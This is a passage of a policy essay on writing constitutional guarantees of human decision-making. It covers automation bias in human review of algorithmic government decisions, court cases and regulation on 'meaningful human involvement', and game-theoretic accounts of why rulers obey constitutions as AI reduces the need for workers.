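| Moving cases | A bill creates a specialist body, or lets an administrator choose the court |
| Narrowing who may sue | New fees, shorter deadlines, or a requirement to be "directly affected" |
| Court-packing | A bill changes the number or retirement age of judges and applies at once to those in office |
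| Calling it advice | Forms and manuals replace "decision" with "recommendation", "score" or "pause" |

### A paragraph against hardball

Following Pozen's advice to remove the opportunity, a drafter could add:

> 13. Paragraph 1 applies to any act that has an effect listed there, whatever the authority calls the act. A shortage of officials or money does not justify an exception. No one may move a case under this article from the court that is hearing it. Any change to the number, terms or retirement age of the constitutional court's judges, or to the way parliament chooses them, requires the procedure in paragraph 6. If a seat on that court stays empty for 90 days, the remaining judges must fill it.

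Under the opening sentence, a person who cannot leave is in detention, whatever the label, and the authority has to produce a signed decision. The rule on shortages puts the cost of unfilled posts on the treasury, which must keep paying benefits that nobody has reviewed. This gives the finance ministry a reason to hire officials, but an equal reason to want them to work faster.

The sentences on the court are the riskiest, because they protect whichever judges are sitting. If Fidesz had adopted them after 2013, they would have stopped Tisza from removing its judges. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee usefully proposed distinguishing judges by whether the opposition had a meaningful part in choosing them. A country should therefore adopt this protection only with a rule that judges need votes from both government and opposition members, and only once it has a court chosen that way.

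The 90-day limit guards against an opposition abusing such a rule by refusing every candidate. It also lets judges choose their own colleagues, which drew criticism in India, but only for seats that politicians have failed to fill.

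## Keeping the human decision from becoming a rubber stamp

Even if a government fills every post and leaves every court alone, software will still make the government's decisions if officials sign whatever it proposes. Paragraph 2 of the sample clause gives an official the authority, time and information to decide otherwise, but it can't make her use them.

### Why people defer to machines

People who work with automated systems tend to rely on them too much and to discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias. A user may overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, or follow its wrong advice.

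Deferring to software that is usually right is often sensible for the user, because most checks take effort and find nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of someone checking a short financial brief drafted by an AI. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, and an error that slips through wastes 600 minutes. A full check therefore saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The paper tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked more as the error rate rose, though not exactly as the paper's model predicted.

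A public agency may have much less reason to check, because the harm from its mistakes falls on other people. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes, correcting a wrongly stopped benefit takes five hours, and one claimant in five complains. A wrong cut then takes up an hour of the agency's time on average. If the agency counts only its own time, and not harm to claimants such as unpaid rent, reviewing every case is worthwhile only when more than a third of the cuts are wrong.

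Fear of blame also discourages people from overruling a machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible if an AI system had spotted the abnormality. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that jurors were more lenient if the radiologist had agreed with the AI, or if they knew how often the AI was wrong.

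The risk is even more one-sided for an official who decides on detention. If she releases a man whom the software rated dangerous and he attacks someone, her name is on the file. If she approves the detention of a harmless man, nobody is likely to find out that he was harmless, because he was locked up.

Poland's job centres show how these pressures add up. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 questions, and people with the third profile qualified for very little help. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reasons included lack of time, fear of having to justify the change to a superior, and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a minister had set the criteria by regulation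 when they belonged in a statute. The ruling did not depend on whether the clerks' involvement was real. The government abolished the system in 2019.

### From Green's review to the experiments of 2025 and 2026

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned solely automated decisions, and others required human discretion or "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people could not provide the oversight these policies required. He also thought the policies did harm, because they made faulty tools look acceptable and shifted responsibility from agencies and developers to the people overseeing the tools. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight worked, and to get approval from a democratic body, before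 using such a tool.

The studies available to Green mostly dealt with older software, such as risk scores. In one of the clearest experiments, a year later, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

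Training does not remove the problem. In a trial from June to August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, those doctors scored 73.3% for accuracy, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted gap of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower.

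*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes people correct a machine. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra task accepted more wrong figures but also more correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, but it was less than a pound and only the top tenth could win it.

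The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or mistyped figures but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions they had to apply. Benefit decisions often depend on definitions, such as whether two people live as a couple, so the errors that matter most to a claimant may also be the hardest for a reviewer to spot. Beck and colleagues also found that people who distrusted AI spotted more of its errors. A government could therefore turn human review into a rubber stamp by hiring reviewers who trust AI.

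Software can also limit what a reviewer thinks of doing. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a system offered the people overseeing it one, two, four or six actions, and they could choose one or reject them all. They rejected them all in 50 of 2,800 decisions. One of the offered actions may have been right, so that alone doesn't prove they were too trusting. But an official whose screen offers "reduce" and "stop" may rarely consider leaving a benefit unchanged.

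#### When people resist the machine

People do not always defer to automated recommendations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of the clearest cases of bias involved online workers judging matters in which they had no stake. The evidence was much weaker for experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs.

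The largest recent experiment, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two equally good models gave 73% of the applicants different scores, and the researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers saw. Seeing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error allows an increase of up to about one point, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and no score triggered a rejection by itself.

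In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a task that 702 members of the public had already done. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. Their training may explain the difference, though the comparison cannot prove it.

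Overruling the machine does not always improve the decision either. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Lee and colleagues cite research finding that Kentucky judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. They also cite a more encouraging study, in which child welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

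The evidence suggests that people can review a machine's decisions when they know the work, have other evidence in front of them and can disagree without extra trouble. A drafter can require some of these conditions, but a government that wants a rubber stamp will try to prevent them.

### How courts and journalists found the missing human

In 2020 and 2021, drivers from Britain and Portugal sued the ride-hailing company Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that at least two employees had to agree before it dismissed anyone. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It pointed out that nobody had spoken to the drivers in person and that Uber had not shown how qualified the employees were.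 It held that the employees' involvement was not much more than a symbolic act, so the decisions were solely automated and Uber had to explain the logic behind them. In a related case, the Dutch courts made Ola, a rival company, explain automated systems that deducted drivers' pay and scored them for likely fraud.

The Uber case is useful to a drafter because the court asked the company to prove that its reviewers had a real influence on its decisions. The drivers knew nothing about the people who had reviewed their files, so they could not have proved that the reviewers had no influence. Paragraph 4 of the sample clause puts the burden of proof on the authority for the same reason. But the remedy, an explanation, was weak because it did not give the drivers their jobs back.

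A doctor's signature on a refusal does not guarantee that the doctor considered the case. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. Software picked out claims where the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and doctors signed the refusals in batches, according to former employees. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and did not use AI, and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. Cigna may well be right about care, but a patient could still get an unexpected bill, and nothing in its reply suggests that a doctor had read her file.

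The person who signs sometimes works for a different organisation from the one that runs the software. In one EU case, the credit agency SCHUFA calculated a score and a bank used it in refusing a loan. The EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision if the bank relied on it heavily. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. SCHUFA had withheld the details of its calculation from the applicant as a trade secret, and the bank did not know them. The EU court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no way to find out how the score was calculated.

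The ruling closes an obvious loophole, but the court did not say how much reliance is too much. A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases surely relies on it too much, while one that follows it in 70% might just agree with it that often. British courts may consider the ruling but need not follow it, because it came after Brexit.

### Who defines meaningful involvement in the UK

Since February 2026, when the UK replaced its version of Article 22, the safeguards for solely automated decisions have applied only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement". The same is true of the ban on using sensitive data without a special ground. Article 22D lets a minister declare by regulation that a type of decision does or does not have such involvement. For example, a minister could declare that a caseworker's click on "confirm" is enough, and the people affected would then lose the safeguards,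 including the right to ask for a person.

Both houses of Parliament must approve regulations, but members can only accept or reject them as a whole and hardly ever reject any. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, regulations for the police may even amend the section that defines the term. A minister could also use the power to strengthen the right, for example by declaring that approving cases in batches is never enough. Letting someone update a definition as software changes is reasonable, but this arrangement gives the job to a minister, whose government is one of the largest users of automated decisions.

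The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a stricter definition on 31 March 2026 in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM). A reviewer must consider the relevant data, be trained to understand the system, and have the authority to change the result. They must review every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

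The ICO found that employers often failed to ensure meaningful human involvement without realising it. Most of those it spoke to thought their recruitment software only supported managers' decisions. In practice, managers read the applications of high-scoring candidates and barely looked at the rest. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the software labels candidates red, amber or green, and the manager glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

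There is reason to doubt organisations' own accounts of how much they check AI output. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of British businesses that had adopted AI, in which 84% said they checked its output and 67% reported significant checking.

The ICO's definition has little force yet. Its consultation closed on 29 May, and the guidance was still a draft in August, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the ICO's duty to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take that code into account, but a minister's regulations would bind them and so would prevail over the code in a conflict.

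### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants or assesses benefit claims, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system, which the act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to competent people.

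*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for giving the provider the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, when the bias depends partly on workload, motivation and how an office is organised, which the deployer controls. The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not achieve much anyway.

Article 14 also does not require a person to decide each case. An agency could let software stop benefits while an official watches a dashboard, as long as the official can step in. Only Article 22 of the GDPR, where it applies, prevents this.

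These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The European Commission said the delay would give time to prepare technical standards. The delay also gives agencies and employers more time to settle into review habits that the rules are supposed to change.

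### How many people real review takes

Counting reviewers is the simplest way to tell whether an agency's human review can be real, because the number is hard to disguise. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and each reviewer works 1,600 hours.

| Time per decision | Hours a year | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 300,000 | 188 |
| 20 minutes | 33,333 | 21 |
| 5 minutes | 8,333 | 5 |
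| 30 seconds | 833 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 seconds (ProPublica's figure for Cigna) | 33 | 0.02 |

An agency with one full-time reviewer for every 100,000 decisions a year can give each decision little more than a minute, whatever its manual requires. Agencies should have to publish how many reviewers they have and how many decisions they make, so that outsiders can work this out.

Nevada planned to move a long way down this table. According to *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025), its employment department announced that AI would draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed with the draft would only have to sign it. One who disagreed would have to revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that this arrangement would make referees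 more likely to agree with the draft. Experts warned that a court hearing a further appeal could not substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a ruling signed carelessly might be very hard to reverse.

Five minutes may still be enough for a simple case, and people who have lost their jobs benefit from a quick ruling. Carefully designed software can save time without replacing judgment. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the kind of claims that courts grant when the defendant, often a debtor, does not respond. A tool that pointed them to the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 6% and cut their review time by more than 25%.

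Clyde (2021) objected in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if there were enough people to review decisions faithfully, they could make the decisions themselves without the automation. This is a good argument against companies that add a reviewer to software they bought to save labour, but it is weaker against the sample clause, which requires a person only for decisions against someone. Software can approve most claims alone and prepare the files for the rest. At $60,000 a year each, reviewers who spend 20 minutes on a case would cost about $1.25 million, or $12.50 per decision, which is little compared with the months of income a claimant may lose.

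### Who still reaches a person

An agency that cannot afford careful review for everyone may give it to those who can cause trouble. Maroussia Lévesque, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, calls this "analog privilege", the unearned ability to bypass AI and be treated personally by people instead (*Analog Privilege*). Her examples include wealthy litigants who hire lawyers while others rely on legal software, and prominent social media users whose posts get a human review. She also describes how predictive tools can flag poor families as possible child abusers when they use public funds for mental health care, while families who pay a private therapist never enter the system.

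The ICO's findings on recruitment show a similar split within a single procedure, where managers consider the strong candidates and software decides on the weak ones. Rights that people have to claim also tend to favour those who are already well placed, as Huq expected of appeals, so Britain's right to ask for human intervention after an automated decision probably helps them most.

Lévesque argues that avoiding AI is a sign of power where the system punishes or controls people, but that being shut out of a useful system is a disadvantage. The sample clause similarly applies only to harmful decisions, and it covers everyone without anyone having to request it. An agency could still send its experienced officials to rich districts and its hurried ones to poor districts, so national averages are not enough to judge the agency.

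If ministers, judges and journalists always reach a person, few people with political influence will notice when everyone else stops reaching one.

### Testing whether the review is real

Campaigners often ask first for the override rate, the share of cases in which the official departed from the machine's advice. Poland's 0.6% was a good reason to investigate, but the rate is a weak measure of the quality of review. Suppose software proposes 100,000 cuts and 3,000 of them are wrong. An office that overrules 3% of the cuts may have caught every mistake, but one that overrules 3% at random catches about 90 and leaves about 2,910 people without money they are owed. A low rate can also mean that the software is good. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

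An auditor could test the review directly by planting errors. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to see whether staff notice. The auditor could take real benefit files that experts have already judged, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and return them to the officials. The auditor would discard the results, so no claimant would suffer. Some of the files must carry correct recommendations, or an official could pass by rejecting everything. If an office caught 60% of 200 wrong files in a year, the margin of error on that rate would be about seven percentage points. In an office of 21 officials, each would see about ten wrong files, so the results would be enough to judge the office but not any one official.

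A planted error works only if it resembles the mistakes the software makes. Beck and colleagues' figures suggest that an agency that plants mistyped dates instead will get excellent results. Officials also review only the cases they receive, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Auditors should therefore also sample decisions that the agency did not send for review.

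A minimum time per case rules out 1.2-second reviews but does little to show that the official reviewed the case carefully. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones, and time was barely related to accuracy until the researchers controlled for other differences between people. An official can also leave a file open while doing something else. A limit on the number of cases per official works better because it removes the reward for rushing. At 20 minutes a case, the limit would be 24 cases in an eight-hour day.

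Software may write the reasons an official gives, but the law in some countries already requires more of the official than a document. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider objections to a development on land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, and he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to know what the objections said and form his own view of them, as Pasquale recounts. An auditor could apply this standard by asking officials to explain a few of their decisions in person some days after making them.

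The law professor Adam Samaha doubted that such "thoughtfulness audits" would work. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and prove, audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to impose them. A constitutional clause can solve the last of these problems, and planted errors make the others smaller, since an auditor then has to count mistakes instead of reading minds. The sample clause could say:

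> 14. An official must record a provisional decision before seeing a machine's recommendation or score. The authority may not supply reasons written by a machine. The ombudsman must limit the number of cases each official decides in a day, so that officials have time to read every file. The ombudsman must also test each office by giving it wrong recommendations. If an office fails the test, another must take over its cases. Every authority must publish each year, for every office, its number of officials and decisions, how often officials departed from a machine's advice, and its test results. No one may use these figures against an individual official. No law or regulation may accept less than paragraph 2 requires.

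Recording a provisional decision before seeing the software's recommendation makes it harder for the software to steer the official. It also provides a better measure of automation bias than the override rate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes measuring this bias by counting the cases in which someone abandoned a right answer for the machine's wrong one. The official may still use software to find documents before she decides. An officer who approves an arrest by radio in an emergency has no time to record a provisional decision, so paragraph 10 should exempt oral decisions.

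The ban on machine-written reasons relies on people's reluctance to do extra work. Under the clause, an official must write reasons to stop a benefit but not to continue it, so a tired official has a motive to let it continue. Some claimants will therefore keep money they should have lost. An official can still get around the ban by asking a chatbot on her own phone, and no auditor will catch every case.

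The last sentence stops a minister from doing what Article 22D allows. The ombudsman's powers are the riskiest part of the paragraph, since an ombudsman loyal to the government could set the limit at 2,000 cases a day. Paragraph 13's rules for constitutional court judges should therefore also cover the ombudsman.

The ban on using the figures against individuals protects officials who overrule the software. Without it, a superior could look up who does so most often and transfer them. The drawback is that a careless official is harder to remove, although retraining is still possible.

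The argument from leverage depends most on officials being willing to refuse, and none of these tests measures that. Planted errors test whether an official is diligent enough to find mistakes in the file. An official who passes every test can still sign an order to detain a strike organiser if the government has all its facts about him right.

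## Why rulers obey constitutions, and what changes when they no longer need workers

Suppose an official refuses to sign a detention order and a court declares the detention void, but the guards keep the cell locked. Even with the sample clause in force, the detainee goes free only if someone the guards obey wants the cell opened. *Parchment and Politics*, by the American legal scholar Levinson (2011), asks why powerful people put up with constitutional limits that stand in their way. Levinson argued that the usual answer among lawyers, that courts enforce the limits, is incomplete, because judges have no soldiers and someone still has to explain why presidents and majorities listen to them. Thomas Hobbes had seen the difficulty in 1651, when he wrote that a sovereign who can repeal a law is not really bound by it.

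One answer is that a constitution lasts when it is self-enforcing, meaning that those in power obey it because they would lose more than they would gain by breaking it. If this is right, a clause needs more than a high amendment threshold. It also needs people who would resist a ruler who ignored it, strongly enough that the ruler would be better off obeying.

### A ruler and two groups

The political scientist Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) turned this idea into a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The numbers here are illustrative, and only their order matters. Suppose that holding office is worth 2 to the ruler, and that groups A and B each have 8. If the ruler seizes something from B, B loses 3 but the ruler gains only 2, because people who fear seizures invest less. Each group chooses whether to resist, and loses 1 if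 it does. If both resist, the seizure fails and the ruler loses office. If only one resists, the seizure succeeds.

| After the ruler moves against B | B goes along | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A goes along | Ruler 4, A 8, B 5 | Ruler 4, A 8, B 4 |
| A resists | Ruler 4, A 7, B 5 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |

If this happens only once, A has no reason to help. Whatever B does, A ends up with 8 by going along and 7 by resisting. B knows it would be resisting alone, so it goes along too, and the ruler gets 4 instead of 2.

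The outcome can change if the players expect to meet again. Suppose a ruler who gets away with the first seizure will take from both groups every year. If A saves 1 now by not helping B, it loses 3 in each later year. A therefore does better by helping B, unless it values each year less than a quarter as much as the year before.

Even then, each group will resist only if it expects the other to resist too. They also have to agree that the ruler has crossed a line, which is hard because people disagree about rights. A written limit helps with both problems. If both groups know the text, and each knows that the other knows it, they can recognise a breach at the same moment and expect each other to act.

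Weingast applied the game to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II rewrote town charters to push his Whig opponents out of local office, and the Tories accepted this. His brother James II then used the same power against the Tories. In 1688 leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and in 1689 Parliament set out in writing what a king could not do.

The ruler can also prevent the groups from uniting by paying one of them. If he takes 2 from B and gives 1 of it to A, A has 9 every year, the ruler has 3, and neither wants to stop. A right to a human decision is vulnerable to this. Most people with steady jobs don't expect software to cut off their benefits, and they may welcome lower taxes. More of them can imagine a government detaining them for something they said, so the rule on detention has more potential defenders than the rule on benefits.

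Mittal and Weingast's *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* uses this theory to derive some conditions for a lasting constitution. The constitution should protect what matters most to the groups able to overthrow it, so that losing power is never a catastrophe for them. It should give citizens clear signals for acting together. It also has to adapt, because new technology or a shift of power between groups can change what each side gains by cooperating. Few democracies have met these conditions for long. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates the half-life of a democratic constitution at sixteen years.

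Signals are rarely as clear as the game assumes. *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics* (Calvert and Johnson, 1998) criticised the view that people agree on a constitution once and it then enforces itself. Politicians keep fighting over what the text means, and settling one dispute is never a perfect guide to the next. If a government cut the time for each review to thirty seconds, it would insist that officials still had enough time, and many citizens would believe it. A detention order that nobody had signed would be harder to explain away. The yearly test results that paragraph 14 requires could also help, because people can agree more easily that a published score has collapsed than that a review has stopped being meaningful.

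### Concessions that last

Weingast's game shows how an existing limit on rulers can hold. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) explains why rulers would agree to one. In nineteenth-century Europe, workers could sometimes threaten a revolution. The elite could promise them higher wages or poor relief, but nothing would force it to keep its word once the unrest had passed. The workers knew this, so promises were not enough to calm them. Giving them the vote was more convincing because it changed who would set taxes in later years.

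Suppose that unrest occurs in one year out of ten, that workers will call off a revolution only for benefits worth at least 30 over the decade, and that the elite can pay at most 10 in any year. A promise of benefits is worth only 10, since the elite will pay only in the year of unrest. If the vote brings workers 4 a year, it is worth 40 over the decade, so they call off the revolution.

The theory implies that an elite facing a constant threat of revolution can buy peace without sharing power, because the threat forces it to keep its promises every year. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this helped to explain why the German government, facing a strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance in the 1880s but did not give up control.

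In 2004, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued instead that much of the British elite wanted a wider vote because politicians with a larger electorate to win over would spend less on favours for a few and more on sewers and clean water. If they are right, elites sometimes extend rights without being threatened. But that elite still employed workers and lived in the same cities as them.

A right is more likely to last if it gives people a share of power and not only a benefit. A promise that software will treat people fairly is a benefit, and like poor relief it depends on next year's government. A rule that nobody may go to prison without an official's signature is a share of power, because it lets some people refuse next year too. But the elite can later try to take back the power it has shared. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) therefore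 argued that democracy is safest when a coup would do the elite great harm or bring it little gain.

Powell (2004) found that large, rapid shifts in the parties' relative power can cause bargains to break down into wars, strikes and revolutions. The side that is gaining strength cannot convincingly promise not to use it later, so the other side may prefer to fight now. Similarly, workers who expect machines to replace them have a reason to demand guarantees while they can still strike, and a ruling group that expects to need them less has a reason to delay.

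The United States before the Civil War shows how such a bargain can fail. According to *American Civil War Project*, the "balance rule" gave the South a veto over national policy and so assured slaveholders that the federal government would not attack slavery. Compromises in 1820 and 1850 preserved the rule, but politicians failed to extend it to new territories, and an attempted compromise in 1861 collapsed. The bargain also did nothing for the enslaved, who had no part in making it. A self-enforcing constitution protects those who can punish rulers for breaching it, and they may use it to oppress everyone else.

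### Rules about rights and rules about who decides

Levinson traced his question to James Madison, who expected written rights to be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. Madison put his hopes instead in structure, which would give decisions to people whose own interests would lead them to respect the constitution. Levinson pointed out that this works only if those people have the right interests and nobody can easily take the decisions away from them. Madison had not explained why rules about structure should last longer than rights.

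A right to a human decision falls between the two, since it protects individuals by specifying who must decide. Officials whose jobs depend on the right have an interest in keeping it, an advantage most rights lack. But those officials can keep their jobs by approving everything put in front of them, so the right gives them no reason to refuse a bad order.

Politicians may also accept limits as insurance. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Tom Ginsburg argued that parties set up strong courts when they fear losing the next election, because the courts will protect them in opposition. Fidesz gave up this insurance when it curbed Hungary's Constitutional Court, and in 2026 the court could not save the president Fidesz had chosen.

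A governing party that might lose power in four years has good reason to keep human judges and officials, because it may need their protection in opposition. A post-labour elite that expected to rule indefinitely would have much less reason to keep them.

### What a breach costs

All the theories above depend on what rulers risk by breaking the rules, and much of that risk has come from ordinary people's power to stop working. A simple model separates the risk that comes from workers from the rest.

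Let a country's yearly output be 100. Let s be the share of output that needs mass cooperation, q the share of people who withdraw their cooperation after a breach, and K all the other costs to the ruler, such as sanctions or a mutiny. If G is what the ruler gains by breaking the rule, he obeys when

100sq + K ≥ G.

Suppose the gain from a breach is 12 and 40% of people withdraw their cooperation, so q is 0.4. If s is 0.6, the ruler loses 24 in output, and the right holds even if K is zero. If s falls to 0.1, the ruler loses 4, so K must be at least 8 for the right to hold.

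| Share of output that needs mass cooperation | Output lost if 40% withdraw | Other costs needed to deter a gain of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 0 |
| 30% | 12 | 0 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 4 | 8 |
| 5% | 2 | 10 |

Below 30%, this resistance alone no longer deters the ruler. Below 12%, no strike is large enough to deter the ruler, because the country would lose less than 12 even if everyone stopped cooperating for a year.

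These numbers are only an illustration, and the model leaves out a lot. It assumes that people stay away from work for a whole year and that the ruler counts all the lost output as his own loss. Most general strikes last days, so they threaten a ruler mainly with loss of office, which belongs in K. The model also treats q as fixed, although Weingast's game is largely about whether people will act together. Rulers can also misjudge the consequences. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Parliament voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April.

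A small group of workers can also stop far more output than it produces. In May 1974 a strike by Protestant workers in Northern Ireland, including power station staff who cut the electricity supply, brought down the region's power-sharing government in two weeks. A few essential workers could therefore keep some leverage after most jobs had gone. They might not use it to protect a constitution, since the Northern Irish strikers used theirs to destroy a constitutional settlement.

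The gain from breaking the rule may change too, though it is hard to say whether it would rise or fall. If machines made a country very rich, paying some officials to review benefit cuts would be a trivial expense. Rulers might also have less reason to detain critics who could no longer threaten them. But they would still have rivals, and they would know that human officials could refuse orders.

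### How AI could reduce the need for people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that advanced AI could bring s close to zero without a sudden takeover. They say people keep the economy and the state working in their interest deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second influence because we have never lived without it.

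They expect competition to wear both away. A company that insists on human staff will lose business to one that uses AI, which works around the clock and can be copied for the price of computing power. Employers and workers who expect a job to disappear will stop investing in the skills for it, which makes it disappear sooner. People who earn less also have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. If governments then get most of their revenue from taxing AI profits, they will have little incentive to represent their citizens.

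In the milder version of their scenario, people live comfortably on investments, public payments or a basic income but lose influence over the economy. The part of the sample clause on benefits would then matter more, because many more people would depend on a payment that software could stop. The clause would also be harder to defend, since a strike by people who live on public payments would do the government almost no harm.

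*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil, which lets some governments prosper without investing in their people. They expect companies to replace their most junior staff first and work upwards until even the executives are unnecessary. Governments and companies would then have no financial reason to pay for schools or listen to workers. Among other remedies, Drago and Laine propose building technology that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. In the model, this would slow the fall in s.

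Pensioners are a good counterexample to both works, since they do little paid work but their votes protect their pensions. People can therefore keep political power without producing much, as long as elections decide who governs. But if a ruler ignores an election result, pensioners depend on workers, soldiers and officials to make him leave, and they would lose that protection if he no longer needed any of those groups.

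Nearly every economy still depends on human work. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has made up around 60% of American output for over a century. But labour's official share of output in the American nonfarm business sector fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 54% in 2025, mostly before companies began using chatbots. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimated that workers received 52.4% of the world's income in 2024, down from 53% ten years earlier.

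The labour share is also a poor measure of s and probably understates it. The owners of a hospital or a port receive part of its income, but hardly any of that income would arrive if the staff stopped working. A large strike would therefore be very expensive today in almost any country, and people who want guarantees still have the leverage to bargain for them.

### What else could restrain a post-labour elite

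If s does fall, the right survives only if the other costs, K, are high enough. In the example, K has to reach 8, and several modest costs could add up to that. But if cheap AI reduces them all at once, having several will not help much.

#### Elites need law among themselves

Rulers need people to help them govern, and those people want protection. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, started from the fact that a leader who has won power is tempted not to reward those who helped him win it. Potential supporters can foresee this, so a leader can recruit more of them if he lets them judge him together, for instance in a council that could turn against him. But once he is secure, he may be tempted to get rid of the council. He would also need fewer supporters if machines did much of the fighting and administration.

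Wealthy people also need the state to enforce rules against one another. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) describes how elites must deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks. This need is a good reason to expect courts and contracts to survive even if most people lose their jobs, but a weaker reason to expect those courts to protect everyone.

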